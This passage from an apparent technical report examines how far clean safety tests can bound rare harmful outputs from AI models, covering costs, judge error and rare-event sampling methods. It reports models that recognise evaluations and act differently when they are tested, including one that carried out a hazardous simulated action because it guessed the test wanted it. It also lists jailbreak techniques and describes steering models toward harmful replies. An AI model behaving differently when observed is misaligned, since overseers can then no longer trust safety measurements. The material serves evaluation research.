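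*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three of its four judges had more missed violations than false alarms. The most lenient, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for each false alarm when it judged without worked examples. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could also produce harmful outputs that evade the judge, which would make past measurements of t too optimistic.

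Asking the same judge several times helps little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found, on a set of checked answers, that ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. If the correlation between repeated ratings is ρ, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 caps it at two however many times the judge rates the item.

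Several recent methods combine a small set of human verdicts with a large set from an LLM judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) widens the margin of error to cover uncertainty about both the model and the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit ε on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, a + (t − a)ε, where t is the share of failures the judge catches and a is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a 1% limit on failures becomes a 5.85% limit on flags. A model that never fails would still be flagged 5% of the time, and distinguishing 5% from 5.85% takes about 4,500 trials even when the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly.

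All of these methods need an estimate of t, which is hard to get when failures are rare. The tester estimates t as the fraction of real failures in a human-checked set that the judge caught. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a random set of 10,000 checked responses will usually contain no failures. Testers can write harmful examples and see how many the judge catches, but then they have to assume that the judge would do equally well on the failures a model produces.

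### Prompts that differ from real use

A clean result bounds the failure rate on the distribution of prompts that the testers used. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as either differed from the real queries, so passing both does not mean a model has been tested broadly.

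People who test for harmful answers naturally use harmful requests, which most chatbot users don't make. The comparison therefore doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Extending a bound from the test to deployment requires an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the test rate. If w were 10, a clean run on 520 prompts would bound the deployment rate at 5.7% instead of 0.57%.

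The assumption fails completely for any kind of prompt that the test leaves out, such as the Welsh requests in the earlier example. If such prompts make up one real message in a thousand, the test can't bound the overall failure rate below 0.1%, however many other prompts the system passes. To certify a rate of 10⁻⁶ by sampling alone, a test has to cover all but a millionth of real use. The developer needs some other reason to expect safe behaviour on the prompts it leaves out.

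A model may also have learned to refuse particular wordings. Kaur cites published attacks that got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A developer can test for this by rewording the prompts and trying kinds of attack absent from the model's training. If the failure rate rises sharply, the clean result on the original prompts depended more on their wording than on any general tendency to avoid harm.

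### Models that recognise a test

Even if test prompts perfectly matched real ones, a clean result would not bound the failure rate in real use if the model could tell from the surroundings that it was in a test and behaved differently there. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures from developers' reports. Signals inside one of Anthropic's Claude models were consistent with recognising a test on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

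If a model recognises 26% of its test prompts and always behaves well on those, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 404 clean prompts instead of 299. At 99% recognition it takes about 30,000, and if the model recognises every prompt, no number of clean results can rule that rate out. The model is also likely to recognise a whole suite at once, since a giveaway phrase in a template appears in every prompt built from it.

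The evidence on how models act when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models showed a gap in the same direction. This could be because the episodes that look most like tests also have the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model correctly identified a simulated test in its reasoning, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the hazardous pour.

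*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring test recognition, notes that the error can go either way. A model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Experiments that change a model's internal signals give more direct evidence of whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said that they were in a test.

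Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work suggesting that models can learn about evaluations in training and behave more safely in them without saying so. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

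### What developers report and what guidance asks for

Kaur reviewed nine model reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine reports included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no report gave the correlations needed to interpret its results. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these reports, and developers now disclose at least one problem that the older reports largely left out, as in the 2026 figures on test recognition.

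Kaur proposes a standard form that developers would fill in for each category of harm. It asks for the following, among other things:

- what counts as one trial, how many there were and how many failed
- the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between them
- the exact upper bound, and a second one that allows for clustering
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one
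- how far the prompts differ from each part of real use

A developer who suspects that a harm is too rare for any feasible test to measure would say so on the form and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur also wants developers to register their plans before testing, and independent bodies to keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

Official guidance calls for sound statistics but sets no minimum number of trials. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical power as examples of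 how to show that an evaluation is sound. It also tells developers to document how the test differs from the real world and to minimise the risk that models deceive their testers.

The chapter's reporting rules specify only one sample size, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help readers interpret the results. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, five examples have about a 5% chance of including a failure. The chapter also accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate", so a developer can follow it without stating a bound on a failure rate.

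NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, published advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, and checking automated judges against people on a representative sample. It mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave and the interpretation of results, so the network gives evaluators no advice on what they can claim from a clean safety test.

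## Cost figures: the smallest rate a given budget can certify

At 95% confidence, it takes about 3/ε clean trials to certify that a failure rate is below ε. If each trial costs c, the whole test costs about 3c/ε, so the lowest rate that a budget of B can certify is about

ε_min ≈ 3c/B.

Suppose a chat reply costs one cent, a long reasoning task costs $3, and a long agent task, in which a model works by itself with software tools for hours or days, costs $300. With $1 million, a tester can certify a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ for chat replies, 9 × 10⁻⁶ for reasoning tasks and 9 × 10⁻⁴ for agent tasks. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials of any kind, which would cost $30,000 for chat replies, $9 million for reasoning tasks and $900 million for agent tasks.

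A fixed ceiling on the number of trials does not account for these differences. Kaur's largest feasible test, 100,000 trials, would cost $1,000 for chat replies and $30 million for agent tasks.

### The cost of generating outputs

Developers charge outside users by the token, a word or part of a word. The table uses autumn 2026 rates from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, and assumes a 200-token prompt and a 500-token reply.

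| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one reply | Lowest rate for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0003 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.005 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.011 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.022 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.027 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both companies charge half as much for requests that can wait. A 50-token refusal from Opus 5.5 costs about a sixth as much as the 500-token reply. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the cost per request rises to about ten cents, and the lowest failure rate the budget can certify rises tenfold.

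The $3 figure for a long reasoning task comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics research problems. GPT-6 Astra cost just under $3 per problem on average. Larger research tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the same model at its highest effort setting averaged $26.91 per task. Half the tasks cost $15.24 or less, but a few long runs pushed the average up, and one task in twenty cost more than $90. The average determines how many trials a budget buys.

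Agent tasks vary most in cost. *DecisionBench* (2026) reports average costs of 7 to 21 cents for short tasks that take a few minutes at most. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. The estimated cost averaged $48.41 per task, ranging from $3.71 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are probably too high because they ignore discounts for repeated input, and an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for input it has stored from earlier steps. If 95% of GPT-6 Astra's tokens qualified for that rate, its cost would fall to about $60 per task.

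*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allowed up to $300 and 72 hours for each attempt to settle an open mathematical conjecture, and 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts used the full $300. The benchmark does not test for harm, but a safety test with tasks of the same length would probably cost about as much to run.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and the third for 51%, because the history that the agent resends keeps growing. Stopping every run after an hour would therefore allow over five times as many trials on the same budget, but a result with no failures would cover only harms that appear in the first hour. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes saving money by predicting how a run will end. This is risky for rare failures, since a predictor trained on hardly any examples may miss the signs.

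A tester also needs enough different tasks. At $300 each, $1 million buys 3,333 runs, but the benchmark by Li and colleagues has only 77 tasks, and they describe writing such tasks by hand as expensive. Running each task 43 times would use up the money but mostly measure the failure rate on those 77 tasks.

### The cost of judging them

The cost of a trial includes both generating the output and judging it, and for chat replies the judging can easily cost more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents for each human judgement of whether a TikTok comment was hate speech, and about a tenth of a cent for each judgement by GPT-5.2. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example, or 93 cents after the researchers discarded unreliable workers' answers. Expert judgement costs far more. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500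 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, five minutes on one response costs about $42.

Testers can save money by having a model judge every reply and sending only the flagged ones to a person. If generating a reply costs g, the model judge costs j, a person costs h and the model flags a fraction f of replies, the cost per trial is

c = g + j + f·h.

The next table applies this to a chat reply that costs one cent to generate:

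| Who judges | Judging cost per reply | Lowest rate for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges every reply | $0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A model judges every reply and a crowdworker checks the 1% it flags | $0.002 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A crowdworker judges every reply | $0.083 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A model judges every reply and an expert checks the 1% it flags | $0.42 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| An expert judges every reply | $42 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

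When an expert reads every reply, generating the replies accounts for less than a thousandth of the total cost, so using a cheaper model would make no noticeable difference. Filtering the replies makes the test about a hundred times cheaper, although the tester needs 11% more trials if the filter catches only 90% of failures. If false alarms raise the share of replies flagged from 1% to 3%, the cost of a test with expert review nearly triples.

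Model judges can be expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model on the researchers' own computers and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, close to what the study paid crowdworkers.

For long agent tasks, generating the output usually costs more than judging it, but judging can cost more. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a judge grades their work against thousands of detailed criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one attempt with OpenAI's older o1 model at $400. Grading it costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with o1. Using o1 instead of the small model as judge therefore raises the lowest rate that $1 million can certify from 0.14% to 0.37%.

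Judging costs almost nothing when a program can check the result. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers to avoid needing a model judge. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only proofs that a computer could verify, and they contrast this with another mathematics test, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written proofs. In a safety test, a program can check whether an agent deleted a file or transferred money, but it can't as easily check whether medical advice is dangerous.

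### What multiplies the bill

A tester who wants a separate bound for each harm category, language and model setup needs a separate sample for each. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that safety results change with a request's wording and language, so a bound for one version of a request may not hold for another.

Suppose a developer tests ten harm categories in five languages, with three system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives the model) and with tools switched on or off. That makes 300 combinations, and $1 million leaves $3,333 for each:

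| Trial | Trials per combination | Lowest rate for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply at $0.01 | 333,333 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Long reasoning task at $3 | 1,111 | 0.27% |
| Long agent task at $300 | 11 | 24% |

Testing in more languages also requires people who can check the judge's work in each language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as its judge and still needed eighteen bilingual annotators to check a 5% sample of 3,000 responses.

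Each new version of a model needs its own test, because a clean result for the old version doesn't bound the failure rate of the new one. *EarlyEval* notes that developers may run a benchmark dozens of times in one development cycle, and a single pass of one coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200. If a developer splits a fixed budget evenly among twelve versions, the lowest failure rate it can certify for each is twelve times higher than if it spent the whole budget on one.

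### What lowers it

Token prices are falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a 20% cut from the price of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of a trial may fall by less if newer models do more work. In *FrontierPhysics*, GPT-6 Sol cost an average of $6.38 per task, 38% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $10.35, and took an average of 194 steps instead of 154.

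One sample can also serve several harm categories if the same tasks give each kind of harm a chance to occur. Certifying a failure rate below 10⁻³ with agent tasks that cost $300 each costs about $900,000. Separate samples for 20 categories would cost $18 million, whereas a shared sample adds only the cost of asking the judge more questions about each run. However, coding tasks that can reveal sabotage provide little evidence about medical advice.

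When failures involve a rare kind of request, it is much cheaper to test only those requests. The earlier limit for weapon instructions was an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Certifying it on ordinary messages would take ten trillion replies, or $100 billion at a cent each. If one message in 100,000 asks for such instructions, testing only those requests takes 100 million independent trials and costs $1 million. More efficient sampling methods can reduce the number of trials further.

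Methods for shrinking benchmarks don't help with certification. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes ways to cut the cost of conventional benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, and of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while ranking models in nearly the same order. These methods pick the questions that best separate good models from bad ones. A hundred well-chosen questions may rank two models correctly, but a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still probably pass all of them.

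### Time

When each trial takes hours or days, a tester can pay to run many at once and finish sooner. Completing 3,333 agent tasks of 72 hours each would take 27 years one after another, but 12 days with 1,000 running at a time. Human review is slower to scale. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* reports that human review took one to two hours per 100 examples. At that speed, one person working full-time would need 15 to 30 years to read 3 million replies, though a large team could share the work.

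A test takes at least as long as one trial, even if all the trials run in parallel. To measure how often people become dependent on a companion chatbot within eight weeks, a tester has to follow each person for eight weeks, however many people take part. Following 8,000 people for one week gives the same total time as following 1,000 people for eight weeks, but it can't reveal a harm that first appears in week five. Simulated users could get through eight weeks of messages in an afternoon, but the tester would have to assume that they change over time as real people do. The developer may also replace the model before a long study ends.

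### Which rates are affordable

The table applies the formula to published costs. The chat row uses Opus 5.5 and includes a tenth of a cent for a model judge, while the other rows exclude any separate judging cost. All rows assume independent trials, one bound and one version of the model.

| Trial | Cost per trial | Lowest rate for $100,000 | Lowest rate for $1 million | Lowest rate for $10 million | Cost of certifying 10⁻⁶ |
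|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | $0.0118 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | $35,000 |
| Agent task of a few minutes | $0.21 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | $630,000 |
| Long reasoning task | $3 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | $9 million |
| Physics research task | $27 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | $81 million |
| Agent task of up to three hours | $48 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $145 million |
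| Agent task of up to 72 hours | $300 | 9 × 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | $900 million |

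## Experiments that measure rare outputs with fewer samples

When failures are rare, nearly all responses from plain sampling are harmless. Several research groups have looked for ways to concentrate samples where failures are more likely and then estimate the failure rate under plain sampling. Some of their methods estimate the probability that one fixed prompt produces a failure, and others estimate the failure rate over a distribution of prompts.

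### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the model under test gives response y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls y a failure and 0 otherwise. After drawing n responses from the proposal, the tester estimates the failure rate as

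(1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the response's weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can produce. A response y is sampled with probability q(y) and then contributes h(y)·p(y)/q(y), so its average contribution is h(y)·p(y). Summing this over all responses gives the failure rate.

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with bomb instructions once in 10,000 responses, and an unsafe version of it does so half the time. Among 1,000 responses from the unsafe version, about 500 are harmful. If each harmful response has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate of the original model's rate is about 0.0001, with a typical error of 3%. Plain sampling from the original model would need ten million responses for the same precision.

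Now suppose the model gives the instructions in two equally common forms, as prose and as computer code. The unsafe version writes the prose form half the time but the code form only once in a million responses. A run of 1,000 responses has a 99.9% chance of containing no code, in which case the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. Repeating the run almost always gives a similar answer, so it doesn't reveal the error. About once in 1,000 runs, a code response appears with a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to 5%, which is 500 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though almost every run gives about half the true rate.

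Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that are failures, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the model's own mix. In the first example r is 1/2 and χ² is zero, so the bracket equals 1. In the second it is about 250,000, compared with 10,000 for plain sampling. A proposal that fails half the time can therefore be 25 times less efficient than no proposal at all. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can't rule this out, because the failures with the largest weights are the least likely to appear.

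Long responses make the problem worse, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the model's probability for each token is 2% higher than the proposal's, a 500-token response has a weight of about 20,000.

### Single tokens from small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a language model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, in a setup where they could check the answers. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text from eight distributions. One distribution consisted of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

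The true rates came from running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimation method then had 65,536 model calls to estimate rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With that many calls, plain sampling would almost always have found none of the rare outputs.

Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of importance sampling, both of which use the model's gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. The first adjusts the probabilities at each input position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both did better than plain sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

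Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The harms that matter usually take a whole response or a series of actions. Models also normally generate text with some randomness, which this experiment turned off.

### Unsafe versions of a model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole harmful responses. They checked the estimates against their brute-force run of 10,000 responses per query. For each of the five models, the table shows the share of the 313 queries that drew at least one harmful response:

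| Model | One response, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their cheaper method builds an unsafe version of the model without retraining it:

1. Record the model's internal activations on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector.
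2. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful responses more likely.
3. Bring the steered model back towards the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by steering only the first few tokens.
4. Try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the queries, and keep the one that comes closest to the ideal proposal.
5. Draw responses to every query from the chosen version, and weight them as above.

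The estimates generally matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. Strong steering produced more harmful responses but risked making them less like the original model's.

The comparison leaves out queries that drew no harmful response in 10,000 attempts, so it tests the method only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Some estimates were far lower. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. Even if that figure is right, it applies only to that exact wording. For a query about ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher.

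The method needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. With a reasoning model, the importance weight also has to cover the reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. Testing longer conversations would also require a simulated user.

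Steering also requires examples of the failure, which are hard to get if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing these examples by retraining a copy of the model in small steps. In each step, they sample a batch of responses from the copy and adjust the copy's weights to raise a surrogate score, which tends to be higher when a failure is near. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and they strengthen it when the importance weights become too uneven.

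The surrogate doesn't have to define the failure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing any delete command. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, this surrogate would miss that kind of failure, and the penalty could not correct for the omission.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 artificial events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards. For one family of events, in which particular tokens appear in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even after accounting for training the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events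 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is precise enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵ but not from 10⁻⁷.

### Inputs that cause most of the failures

The proposal can change the prompts instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems built from templates in which names and numbers vary. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

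They found that a few of the values filled into a template cause most of the mistakes. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when one area was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

The method starts by drawing problems uniformly and collecting the ones the model gets wrong. It then raises the probability of the values that appear in those problems, draws a new batch and repeats this ten times. The final proposal mixes in 10% to 50% of uniformly drawn problems so that no importance weight can become very large. The tester needs only answers from the model, but must know every possible prompt and its probability.

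The largest reduction in samples was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with the area of 35. Most of the other reductions were between 1-fold and 17-fold. The 156-fold reduction was for measuring the failure rate of a majority vote among 16 answers to the same problem. With a vote among four answers, the reduction on that template was 1.06-fold, because occasional random slips made up more of the failures. Most users get a single answer, so they would be exposed to these slips.

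When a million trials contained no failures, Kim and colleagues reported the ordinary exact bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. The method adjusts its sampling based on the failures it finds, so without any it keeps drawing problems uniformly, which is plain sampling. It can therefore measure a known weakness with fewer samples, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for a clean result. The measured failure rates were also above the five-nines level, ranging on one template from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

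### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before its safety training. Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses the whole range of models between the two versions. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The method takes a weighted average of the two versions' logits, with weight α on the safe model and 1 − α on the unsafe one, and samples the next token from the resulting probabilities. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves from the unsafe model to the safe one.

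The tester starts near the safe end and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until the blend complies with a harmful request at least half the time. The tester then raises α again, sampling more responses at each step, until none is harmful. When the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so the tester can extend the line to the safe model, where α is 1. If the rate is 10% at 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, extending the line gives an estimated rate of 10⁻⁶ for the safe model.

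In an experiment on Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, the unsafe version was a copy with its internal "refusal direction" removed. The test used harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate prompts the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would refuse every time. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also outperformed importance sampling.

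This score measures how well the method ranks prompts, so it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate. Small errors in the line also grow when the tester extends it. In the example above, making the line 10% steeper around its midpoint lowers the prediction from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

More seriously, the two versions may fail in different ways. Suppose the safe model leaks a password by quoting it once in a million responses and by hiding it in a code comment once in 100,000. If the unsafe version almost always quotes the password, the blends will mostly do the same, and extrapolating the line will give an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 times that. One proposed remedy is to limit how much more likely any token can be under the unsafe model than under the safe one. This would stop one type of failure from crowding out the others, but the trend might no longer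 be a straight line.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ be events of increasing severity, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself as the last. Then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

If each factor is one in ten, six stages reach one in a million. For example, a tester who wants to know how often a model writes extremely long answers can proceed as follows:

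1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of those answers sets the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the answer stays above the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Keep the 100 with the longest answers, raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the length that counts as a failure.

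Each tenfold drop in probability takes 900 new trials, so reaching one in a million takes 5,500. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million trials to match it. Reaching 10⁻¹² with the same precision would take twice as many stages and about twice as many prompts in each, so the total number of trials would rise about fourfold. In this favourable case, the number of trials grows with the square of log(1/p), where p is the failure rate, instead of with 1/p.

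The favourable case requires severity to rise gradually, so that the prompts with the worst answers lead towards the failure. It also requires the random changes to reach every important group of failing prompts. A model that either refuses completely or gives full instructions may produce no halfway answers to select. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores, and when nearly every response scores zero, the tester can't pick out the worst tenth.

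*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called RARETRAP. It needs only prompts and responses, so it works on closed models. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small open model, which gives it a distribution of prompts that it can change in small steps. The team measured how often these prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens or to endless repetition. Both waste computing power but are not harmful in the way bomb instructions are.

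For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. The estimated rate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 trials. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number of trials. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 trials. Plain sampling would have found about 25 cases in that number, so the method saved few trials. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough.

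Eshra and colleagues also ran plain sampling on four test set-ups, and the results agreed with their own method's estimates. They make no claim about their method's accuracy at much lower probabilities, where they had nothing to compare its estimates with.

The larger limit is that the prompts are artificial. A string of forty random tokens looks little like a user's message, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. The results also depend on which model supplies the vocabulary. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

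### Estimating without sampling

All the methods so far need to find examples of the failure, or of something close to it. Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, also wanted methods for cases where the search is hopeless. A model might, for instance, output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but it is easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

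One method records the model's internal activations on random inputs. It splits each record into the part that most favours the target token and the remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so about 65,000 real records give over 4 billion artificial ones. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, while its construction only guarantees that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the result.

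The centre has since developed a method that runs no inputs through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the averages and correlations of the network's internal values, along with some finer statistics. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they estimated how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error under 30%. At that probability, 5,695 random samples would usually include no case above the threshold.

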